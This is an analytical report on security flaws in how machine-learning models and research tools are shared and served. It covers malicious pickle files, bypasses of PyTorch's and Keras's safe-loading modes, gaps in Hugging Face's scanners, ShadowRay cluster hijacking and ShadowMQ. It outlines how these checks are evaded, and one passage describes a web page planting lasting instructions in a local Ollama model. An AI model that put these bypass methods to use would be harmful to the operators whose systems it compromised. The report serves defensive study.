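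By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4% of the repositories, almost 300 times the rate of malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found. Most of the gap probably comes from Protect AI's definition. The company flags any ability to run arbitrary code "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. One model can have many issues, so 352,000 is not a count of attacks.

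A flag of this kind shows that a file can do something risky when someone loads or runs it, not that the file does anything harmful or that its author meant it to. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses in models of getattr, a Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and none was malicious. A malware-signature tool used by Siddiq and colleagues flagged 2,562 Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than 80% of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D graphics format. JFrog (2025), another company that scans models for Hugging Face, complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners. JFrog was announcing a competing product, but the academic results are consistent with its complaint.

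A model without a flag can still be unsafe. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Protect AI's public database listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026. That is fewer than in 2025, but the two totals may cover different levels of severity, so the drop doesn't show that Hugging Face became safer. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 repositories.

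The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing its own software. Next came a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which the database flags for code execution through pickle. The list also includes Ultralytics' YOLO11, a popular model for detecting objects in images, in the company's own repository. Calling all of these models malicious would be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues refer to such models as "confirmed malicious" at one point, but they describe an attack through the sentiment classifier only as plausible.

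Their stronger finding is that, in 1,156 non-test Python files that mention a flagged model, none of the common patterns included a check on where the model came from or what was in it. Some developers had also switched on trust_remote_code in the same line. If an attacker took over one of these models, little in the code would stop the next download from running. Files also spread when people build on a model. Of 24 models adapted from the sentiment classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

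## Do safer file formats and settings close the gap?

Safer file formats and settings close only part of the gap. The formats stop the simplest attack, in which a pickle file names a harmful function and Python calls it. But running a model also requires a program that builds the model around its weights, and researchers keep finding flaws in those programs, including some that their developers had called safe.

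Developers have tried two main fixes. One is to store only the weights and get the model's structure from elsewhere. The other is to keep the whole model in one file but describe its structure as data, often in JSON, a text format for names, numbers and lists.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for safer file formats and settings in the official documentation of TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They listed 13 ways to save a model and classified seven as security-oriented, because the developers claim some protection or the design provides it. The other six can run arbitrary code by design, and each of the five frameworks still documents at least one of them.

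A format that doesn't use pickle can still be dangerous. TensorFlow's SavedModel stores a graph of operations, but TensorFlow's developers call it insecure for untrusted models. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who used TensorFlow's ordinary functions to access files and the network while a model was making predictions.

### Storing only the weights

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that people could share weights without sharing code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file begins with a JSON header of at most 100 MB that describes the arrays of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the pickle attack doesn't work on it. A program can also read one array without processing the whole checkpoint, which gives researchers a practical reason to switch.

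Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on the Hugging Face Hub. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use the format to save models.

Hugging Face and two AI developers, EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned an outside audit of safetensors. The results persuaded all three to move towards making it their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The auditor, Trail of Bits (2023), was more cautious than that title, writing that its reviews are time-limited and that nobody should treat the findings as a comprehensive list of flaws.

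A safetensors file doesn't include the model's structure, so people who want to use a model with a new structure may still have to run Python files from its publisher.

Converting old models also carries a risk, because a program usually has to open the pickle file to extract the weights. Hugging Face runs a service that converts models for users. The Hacker News reported that HiddenLayer, an AI security company, had found a way to hijack the service with a malicious model. An attacker could then tamper with other models submitted for conversion and propose changes to any repository on the site under the conversion bot's name.

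### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but limited what it can do. If the weights_only setting is on, PyTorch reads the file with its own pickle loader, which can't import anything and calls only the functions and classes on an allowlist, mainly those needed to rebuild arrays of weights.

The setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, who announced the change on the project's developer forum, predicted that it would "incrementally improve" safety. As a reason for the change, the developer cited a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's large training jobs, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. People who write research software usually assume that colleagues, such as this intern, can be trusted.

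The restriction stops some harmless files from loading, including old checkpoints that contain a whole model object and many that contain NumPy arrays. PyTorch's documentation shows that the error message gives two options, both meant only for files from a trusted source. Users can add the missing function to the allowlist, or they can turn the restriction off, which "will likely succeed" but may run arbitrary code. A researcher in a hurry may not consider whether the source is trustworthy. An administrator can prevent the second choice with an environment variable that forces the restricted mode regardless of each program's own setting.

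For years, PyTorch's documentation recommended the restricted mode as safe. The first problems came from TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving models as programs that can run without Python. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) showed that PyTorch would load a TorchScript file in restricted mode, and that when the user gave the model an input, the program inside could overwrite any file the user's account could change. An attacker could use this to replace a pickle file that another program would later load without restrictions.

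Zhou and Song, two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, turned the same weakness into full code execution. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) describes how they noticed that the restricted mode accepted TorchScript and then searched TorchScript for flaws. The allowlist didn't stop them because it applied to pickle, and TorchScript files went through different code. According to *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, Conference Intel's summary of their talk, that code offers more than 2,000 built-in operations, including one that writes files and one that reads them. The summary also reports that the attack worked against vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers.

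OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.3 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix. Fedora's copy of the fix makes the restricted mode refuse checkpoints in an old .tar format. Version 2.6.0 was also the first release with the restricted mode on by default, so the flaw mostly affected careful users who had turned that mode on themselves in earlier versions.

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a list of the restricted mode's limits to the documentation. A file can still crash the program or use up its resources. The developers try to prevent memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, but warn that it might still happen. A file can also load without trouble but produce an unexpected object that causes corruption later, in the user's own code.

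Three months later, a flaw of this kind became public. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), published on January 27, describes a checkpoint that can corrupt memory in restricted mode and might let an attacker run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8, credits Zhou again and gives two causes. The loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries (Python's lookup tables) to other kinds of object. It also didn't check that an array's stated size matched the data in the file, so PyTorch could treat a small block of memory as a much larger one. An allowlist can't stop either problem, because the file never names a forbidden function.

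Another researcher reported a very similar size mismatch a month before that record appeared. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) writes that PyTorch's security team received the report on December 23, 2025 and closed it as out of scope on January 29. Cherny, who works for the security company Cato Networks, gives no CVE number for the flaw. If it is the flaw Zhou found, version 2.10.0 fixes it.

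Many users won't have that version. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable. The newer package, version 2.6.0, has the TorchScript repair but not the memory repair. There may also be more flaws to find. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers at Black Hat Asia 2026 again used a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw in restricted mode, and attacked a live installation of the search software OpenSearch with it.

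The restriction is still worth keeping on. With a current version of PyTorch, an attacker has to find and exploit an unknown bug to get past it, whereas without the restriction they only have to name a function.

### Describing the whole model as data

Many researchers want one file that restores the complete model. Keras, Skops and ONNX all offer this without relying on pickle, but they differ greatly in how much freedom they give the file's author.

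A .keras file is a ZIP archive that contains a JSON description of the model's layers. Keras reads the description, finds the code for each layer and builds the model. If a user puts their own function into a "Lambda" layer, Keras stores the function's compiled Python code in the file. The safe_mode setting, on by default, blocks Keras from loading such code.

Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, does a similar job for scikit-learn models. It lists any object types in the file that aren't trusted by default, and loads the file only after the user approves them. This works only if the user can tell a dangerous type from a harmless one.

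ONNX is much stricter. It stores a model as numbers and a graph of operations from a fixed list. It doesn't keep the original Python object, so the loader doesn't need to look up Python functions. Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models, but recommend it only for making predictions because it is poorly suited to further training. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it. Developers can also add operations from outside libraries, so it again matters who wrote them. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely, though they did not try to break it.

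A JSON file can't run anything by itself, but if it contains the name of a Python function, and the loading program finds that function and calls it, the result is the same as with pickle. Digregorio and colleagues therefore argue that the risk depends on how much a file can express rather than on whether its format looks like data or code.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

The team tested this by manually searching the source code of the two tools advertised as offering both a complete model and security, Keras in safe mode and Skops. Until then, nobody had recorded a CVE for safe mode or the .keras format, and Skops had only one. Those numbers were poor evidence of safety, because Keras's developers had fixed at least one related problem without publishing an advisory, almost a year after someone reported it to a bug-bounty site.

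The team found six ways to run arbitrary code while a model loads.

| Software | How the attack works | CVE and score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The JSON text names any Python function as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 (7.3) | Allowlist of modules, in version 3.9 |
| Keras | A Lambda layer calls Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 (8.6 each) | Stricter check on the imported object, and a blocklist |
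| Keras | The file uses the older HDF5 format, for which Keras ignores safe mode | CVE-2025-9905 (7.3) | Safe mode covers HDF5, in version 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The file starts from a trusted object and follows its attributes to dangerous functions | CVE-2025-54413 (8.7) | User sees and approves each attribute, in version 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Skops checks one name but uses another | CVE-2025-54412 (8.7) | The names must match, in version 0.12.0 |
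| Skops | A tool for documenting models loads files that aren't ZIP archives with joblib, which uses pickle | CVE-2025-54886 (8.4) | User must allow pickle, in version 0.13.0 |

The Keras repairs show how hard it is to check names. After the first report, Keras accepted only functions from a short list of modules, most of them its own. The team then searched those modules and found a function that changes Keras's internal settings. Their model called it to turn safe mode off, then called Keras's loading function to open another model without protection. A researcher at JFrog independently reported part of this attack, a way to make Keras download files.

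Reviewing a Skops file carefully would not have revealed either attack. In the attack that exploited mismatched names, the user saw what looked like an ordinary scikit-learn component, while Skops loaded a function the attacker chose from one of Python's standard modules. In the attack through attributes, the user saw only a harmless type such as a whole number.

Exploiting the HDF5 flaw took no skill. Keras had always allowed arbitrary code in HDF5 files, and turning on safe mode had no effect for that format and produced no warning.

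### Is safe mode a security boundary?

Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras, marked the HDF5 flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it would no longer "treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that the name was perhaps a poor choice. The team wrote that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python because "models are code".

The security team added that Keras's own developers might disagree, and they did when the researchers contacted them through GitHub. The developers acknowledged the problem and extended safe mode to HDF5 files. Google also assigned the flaw a CVE.

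Both responses are reasonable. The repair protects people who believed the setting applied to every file. Google's reply is better guidance for anyone deciding whether to open a stranger's model. But if Google rejects later reports about safe mode for the same reason, Keras could have fewer CVEs without being any safer, which would mislead anyone who counts flaws.

Security fixes help only people who install them, and old versions of Keras remain popular. Digregorio and colleagues checked downloads in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0, which fixed a critical security flaw. That version was downloaded the most, but two versions from 2023 ranked next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so these figures are not counts of people.

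### Settings files that name a function

An organisation that accepts only safetensors files can still run an attacker's code if it does not check the text that comes with them. In January 2026, Unit 42 described this problem in three libraries created for research. NVIDIA's NeMo is used to build many kinds of AI model, Salesforce's Uni2TS forecasts trends, and FlexTok, by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, processes images.

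All three libraries relied on Hydra, a library that Meta maintains for managing settings. Researchers write the name of a component and its options in a text file, and Hydra's `instantiate` function finds and creates the component. The three teams needed this only for parts of their own libraries, but Hydra accepted the name of anything Python can call, including functions that run text as code. Whoever wrote the settings could therefore choose such a function and the text it ran.

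Each library stored its settings in a different place. A NeMo model is an archive that holds a settings file next to the weights. Uni2TS accepts only safetensors for weights, but it read its settings from a separate file in the same repository. FlexTok could also read settings from the header of the safetensors file, where the format allows simple text. A file with malicious settings in its header would still be valid safetensors, and it would be harmless until FlexTok passed the text to Hydra.

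Unit 42 reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025, and all of them fixed their code that year. NVIDIA's flaw, CVE-2025-23304, seems to have existed since at least 2020, and version 2.3.2 fixed it. Salesforce's is CVE-2026-22584. Models that depend on the three libraries have tens of millions of downloads, but by December 2025 Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. Unit 42's parent company sells a product that detects malicious models, so Unit 42 has an interest in the subject, but the vendors confirmed the flaws.

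More libraries could have the same flaw. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. A library can use Hydra safely, so each one would need to be checked for the flaw.

Attackers can exploit settings without Hydra too. JFrog found that MLflow, the tracking tool, copied text from a settings file into an error page without making it safe to display. An attacker could put a web script in place of a data column's name. If the user was working in JupyterLab, a notebook program, the script could add Python code to the notebook and run it.

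### Why NeMo's check works better than a blocklist

Hydra's developers responded with a warning in the documentation and a blocklist of dangerous functions. Hydra compares the name in the settings with the blocklist before it imports anything, and it refuses only exact matches. The check is easy to get around because one Python function can have many names. If a module imports Python's operating-system tools, an attacker can also reach those tools through that module, using a longer name that isn't on the list. Hydra's developers say that the list is incomplete and that nobody should rely on it alone. As of January 2026, the blocklist was not yet part of any Hydra release.

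An allowlist of names would have a similar weakness. One of NeMo's own modules imports the operating-system tools, so a name that begins with "nemo" can refer to the function that runs system commands. Checking only the start of the name would let it through.

NeMo checks the name first. It then imports the object and checks whether it is a version of an expected class and whether the module that defines it is on an allowlist. A Python function normally keeps a record of the module where it was defined, regardless of the name used to import it. The command function comes from a module called "posix", which isn't part of NeMo, so NeMo doesn't call it. NeMo repeats the check for every name nested deeper in the settings, since an attacker could otherwise hide a harmful component inside a permitted one.

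The check still protects users only if everything on the allowlist is harmless. The second Keras attack succeeded because Keras's own modules contained a function that could turn safe mode off. NeMo requires components to belong to expected classes, and Keras's developers later added a similar rule. Both rules should make this kind of attack harder.

NeMo also had a much simpler flaw. Cherny found that several of its tools for importing models from Hugging Face had trust_remote_code permanently set to true. Users who imported a model this way ran whatever Python files came with it, without choosing to or being warned. Hugging Face leaves the option off by default, so NeMo's developers had removed a protection that users probably thought they had. Cherny reported the flaw in September 2025, and NVIDIA disclosed it in February 2026 as CVE-2025-33236, with a severity score of 7.8.

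Hugging Face's own software has had similar problems. Its Transformers library contained the unrestricted load described in the previous section, and *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) describes a flaw that let malicious models run code.

### What the scanners missed

A model hub could in principle catch malicious files that a framework fails to stop. Digregorio and colleagues compared Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub, and found that only Hugging Face documents any scanning. With the company's permission, they uploaded an undisguised example of each of their six attacks. They did this several weeks after the CVEs were public, so the scanners' makers had time to react.

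Hugging Face uses four scanners. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, found no issue in any of the six files, and Picklescan labelled them all "not a pickle". The other two scanners gave mixed results.

| Attack | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, any function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode turned off | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
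| Keras, older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, attributes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, mismatched names | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, joblib | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The two "Safe" labels are the most worrying result. None of the scanners supports the Skops format, so none could have found the attack, yet Hugging Face combined their outputs into a "Safe" label. The company had itself promoted Skops as a secure way to share models.

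Picklescan missed a malicious pickle among the six files because its name ended in .skops. When the researchers uploaded the same file with a name ending in .pkl or .pt, Picklescan flagged it. PyTorch and joblib can open a pickle file whatever its name is, so an attacker can rename one without stopping it from loading. JFrog also found flaws that let malicious files pass Picklescan as safe, according to The Hacker News.

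The scanners also flagged harmless models. The researchers uploaded Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and Hugging Face labelled them "Unsafe". Protect AI's "suspicious" rating for the attack on safe mode came from the same rule, which flags any Lambda layer. People who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

This test covered six attacks and a few comparison files, too few to estimate the scanners' error rate. It shows that "no issue" can mean either that a scanner found nothing or that it couldn't read the file. A hub could fix that quickly by adding a separate label for unsupported formats.

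### How users understand "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact. They did not mention that the study was about security, to avoid influencing the answers. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Nine of those 53 were mainly cybersecurity specialists.

The participants saw four short programs that load a shared model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. In each pair, only the security setting differed. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each program and explained any discomfort.

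| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the effect was about twice as large for Keras. Half of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. Among everyone else, more than 90% did not list code execution as a concern. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

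Participants had some reason to feel more comfortable, since both settings do block real attacks. The survey was small, and its participants were not a random sample. It also cannot show that the word "safe" caused the larger jump for Keras, because the researchers told participants that the restricted PyTorch program needed the model's code from another source, which may have worried some of them.

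When weights_only is off, loading a checkpoint can run any code its author put in it. In their answers about PyTorch, almost half of these experienced users did not mention that risk. The setting's name describes only what PyTorch loads, so users can't tell from it what can happen when the setting is off.

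## What happens when research code is put on a network?

A program that listens for messages on a network is easier to attack than one that only loads checkpoints, because anyone who can reach it can send it a malicious message without waiting for somebody to load a file. Several popular machine-learning tools run code that arrives in a message without checking who sent it. Criminals have taken over hundreds of clusters this way, often to mine cryptocurrency.

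### Why large models need a network

The largest models don't fit into the memory of one machine, so several machines train each model together and exchange partial results throughout. After training, one process passes each request for the model to workers, often on other machines, and collects their results. Users also need a way to start jobs on the cluster from their own computers.

A program receives these messages through a port, a numbered entry point on a machine. An operator can shut out all other machines by making the program listen only on "localhost", the address a machine uses for itself. But software on a cluster has to listen on an address that other machines can reach, and it often listens on all of a machine's network interfaces. Who can connect then depends on firewalls and other network settings, which the people running the model may not manage.

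Research code becomes dangerous on a network when it lacks authentication and accepts messages that contain code, either as a plain command or inside a pickled object. Both shortcuts make sense among colleagues, but together they let anyone who can reach the port run any program on the machine, and often on the rest of the cluster too. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, since an attacker can send an encrypted message as easily as an unencrypted one.

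### Ray's job interface

The cluster software Ray is the best-documented case. Port 8265 serves both its dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, and its Jobs API, which runs commands that users submit. The commands don't have to involve machine learning, and until November 2025 Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent them.

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of authentication. It has a severity score of 9.8, but Anyscale wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it was not a vulnerability "or even a bug", because Ray exists to run code that users send it.

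### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a series of attacks through the Jobs API. Oligo, which sells software that monitors running programs for signs of attack, named the attacks ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each containing many machines, which is consistent with the "thousands" of servers in the title. The victims included medical companies, universities and video analytics firms.

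Most of the clusters already contained a cryptocurrency miner or a reverse shell, which is a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The first miner Oligo noticed dated from February 21, 2024. Oligo also wrote that the attacks had been going on for seven months, but the evidence for that is weaker. An internet address involved in the attack had accepted connections on the relevant port since September 5, 2023, which is consistent with an earlier break-in but doesn't prove one.

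The machines held database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Many clusters ran with root privileges. For most of these secrets, Oligo showed only that attackers could have taken them. It had direct evidence for the machines' own password files, because Ray's job history listed the commands that had read them. A stolen Hugging Face token may also let an intruder replace the victim's published models with malicious ones.

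Oligo estimated that the affected machines and their computing power might be worth almost a billion dollars. This is not an estimate of what the victims lost. At the highest Amazon price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year for one machine, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

A second campaign was under way in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, also written for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440. The attackers first sent Ray servers across the internet a harmless job that told each one to contact an address they were watching. Any server that made contact would evidently run their commands. They then submitted harmful jobs, and when one failed, Ray's detailed error messages helped them correct it.

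To spread within a cluster, the attackers used Ray to list the cluster's machines and schedule their program on each one. To make detection less likely, they aimed to use only about 60% of the processors, gave the miner the name of an ordinary system process, and hid its use of graphics chips from Ray's dashboard. Their program also shut down rival groups' miners. Every 15 minutes, infected machines fetched the latest version of the program from GitLab, a code-sharing site.

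GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, 2025, after a report from Oligo, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by November 10. When the GitHub copy went offline a week later, they opened another the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote some of the attack code, because it contained the kind of unnecessary output and explanatory comments that such models produce. That is plausible, but the attack didn't require a language model. The attackers used Ray servers that accepted jobs from strangers, so they didn't need a programming error in Ray.

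### How many Ray servers are exposed?

The figure of 230,000 exposed Ray servers comes from Lumelsky and Elbaz's article. They give "more than 230,000" in the introduction but later write that Oligo's own scans found over 200,000. In the charts, they credit Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. They also write that Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

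The growth since 2024 is also uncertain. The article compares the new total with "the few thousand" servers that Oligo saw during its first investigation, but a chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would imply an earlier total of about 20,000. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had identified only 315 affected hosts as of March 28, 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but thousands were still exposed*. More than three-quarters of those hosts showed a login page, so some may have had protection in front of Ray.

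Censys found about 183,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, and more than 294,000 in a later count, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. If Ray is one of the 43, the October count for all the tools together was lower than the 230,000 Oligo found for Ray alone a month later. The 230,000 is best read as the number of servers that appeared to be running Ray in one company's scans. The hundreds of clusters in which Oligo saw signs of an intruder are firmer evidence of harm.

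### Two years to add a token

Anyscale promised in November 2023 to add authentication in a future release, and did so two years later in version 2.52.0. When token authentication is on, Ray accepts requests only from machines and users that present the same secret text, called a token. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described token authentication as "a missing layer" in Ray's security.

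Version 2.52.0 left the feature off unless operators set an environment variable, so people who upgraded and changed nothing still had an open job interface. The announcement nevertheless called the feature "opt-out", which normally means that it is on by default.

Ray's developers have since changed the defaults in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication when a script starts a cluster on its own machine. If an operator starts a cluster from the command line without a token, that version prints a warning and leaves the cluster open. In mid-November 2026, the documentation for the current release still instructed operators of remote clusters to turn on token authentication themselves. Version 2.61 is supposed to turn it on for every cluster. According to the development version of the documentation, a cluster without a token will then fail to start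 unless the operator has explicitly turned authentication off.

Everyone on a Ray cluster shares the same token, so it doesn't restrict what each person may do. The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it as plain text. Ray also sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so somebody listening on the network could copy it. For these reasons, Ray's documentation still warns against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

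### Reaching Ray through a web browser

If a researcher runs Ray on a laptop and lets it listen only on localhost, no other machine can connect to it, but the laptop's web browser can. The browser runs code from every site its user visits. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page use the browser to submit a job to Ray.

Ray's developers had anticipated that web pages might try to reach it. Browsers send an identifying line of text called the User-Agent, which normally starts with "Mozilla", so Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent started that way. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that this failed because the web standard allows code on a page to change the User-Agent. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but Chrome doesn't allow the change, so it couldn't be used for the attack.

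Browsers have another protection, the same-origin policy, which limits how code from one website can interact with another. Attackers get around it with DNS rebinding. A site's name, such as example.com, points to a numerical address, which the site's owner can change. After the page has loaded, the attacker makes the name point to the visitor's own machine. The name hasn't changed, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the page send it a job. The victim only has to open the page or see a malicious advertisement.

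The flaw in Ray has a severity score of 9.4, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Ray 2.52.0 fixed it by replacing the check on the User-Agent with proper controls on requests from browsers. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) traces the problem to the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate users on critical parts of the interface.

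On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until August 20 to fix the flaw, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls one of the shortest deadlines the agency sets. The repair had by then been available for almost nine months, so only agencies that hadn't updated needed to act.

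CISA didn't publish details of the attacks. The security company Bitsight had seen one botnet, a network of hijacked machines, try to use the flaw on November 24, 2025, two days before the flaw's CVE record appeared. The attempt could not have worked. Godinho notes in *RondoDox Botnet* that the attackers' requests carried identifying text starting with "Mozilla", and Ray rejected such requests. CISA presumably based its listing on other attacks. The attempt still shows how quickly criminals pick up new research, since the botnet's operators must have found the published demonstration before the CVE record appeared.

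Other local AI tools can have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could use DNS rebinding to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, when NVIDIA's NemoClaw used it on Windows. Ollama's interface had no authentication, so the page could have planted lasting instructions in the model.

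### Is a documented danger a vulnerability?

Anyscale has argued that CVE-2023-48022 gives attackers no new abilities, because Ray is designed to run code for anyone who can send a request to its dashboard. In the company's view, access should be controlled outside the cluster, and Ray's documentation tells operators to keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale also worried that a password might give users "the facade of security" and lead them to neglect the network around the cluster.

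Oligo reports that Anyscale considered authentication overdue but postponed it, partly because it was complicated and might break existing programs.

Critics reply that few users work under the conditions the documentation describes. Oligo found that ready-made deployment code on GitHub often made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. An operator who followed these examples could create the situation the security page warns against. Industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the Jobs API, though Oligo doesn't say how many it asked.

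The dispute can also hide the danger. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label "disputed" and gives Anyscale's position. The label means that the CVE Program hasn't decided who is right, but according to Oligo, many scanning tools ignore disputed records. In March 2024, Google's OSV database didn't contain this record, although it has since been added. MITRE, the source of the disputed record, also lists ShadowRay in its catalogue of real attacks, MITRE ATT&CK (2024), which states that attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022 to steal computing power and expose sensitive data.

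PyTorch's developers make much the same argument about CVE-2024-48063, the disputed flaw described earlier. Tenable lists it as a flaw in RemoteModule, a feature that lets one machine run part of a model on another. The PyTorch developers' case is somewhat stronger than Anyscale's. The processes in a PyTorch training job mainly need to communicate with one another, so operators have little reason to let anyone else connect. Ray's job interface is for people who submit work from their own computers, so operators have good reason to make it reachable.

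In November 2025, on the day Ray 2.52.0 came out, the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck published a separate CVE for leaving token authentication off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that VulnCheck withdrew it on December 2, after the CVE Program had applied its policy for disputes. The stated reason was that the CVE "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". It also overlapped with the older record. The decision settled how to classify the default but did little to establish whether the default was wise. VulnCheck's original text had noted that Anyscale planned to change the default.

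Anyscale showed that Ray worked as documented and that attackers didn't need a coding error to take over a cluster, but not that Ray had to work this way. Anyscale's own commercial service already used authentication, and Ray still runs users' code now that it has tokens. The worry about false security is reasonable, given how limited the tokens are, but Anyscale offered no evidence that users would become more careless.

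The critics' evidence shows that a warning in the documentation failed to protect many real clusters. The count of exposed servers is a poor measure of how many clusters were unprotected, and Oligo has a commercial interest because it sells a product for this problem. Still, the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns submitted jobs without credentials, so requiring a token by default would have stopped them at that step.

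CVE-2025-62593 is harder to reconcile with Anyscale's original position, because users could follow the advice about networks and still be attacked. Even when Ray was closed to other machines, the attack could reach it through the user's everyday browser. Saglam wrote in 2026 that a token would defeat this attack even if every other check failed, and that isolation and authentication complement each other. Anyscale has thus moved much closer to its critics, but CVE-2023-48022 remains disputed.

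Some companies now supply the protection that Ray's documentation leaves to operators. Red Hat, for example, builds a "controlled network environment" for Ray into OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI software. This does not help a laboratory that installs Ray without such a platform.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

Ray's job interface accepts commands openly, but many inference servers receive code less visibly, inside a pickled object. In November 2025, Oligo Security described this problem in six such projects and named it ShadowMQ.

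All six used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The servers accepted such messages over the network without authentication, so anyone who could reach the port could attack the server by sending a malicious pickle.

Oligo first found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its language models. It then searched other projects and found nearly identical code.

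| Software | CVE | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data |
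| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Had not fixed it by November 2025 |

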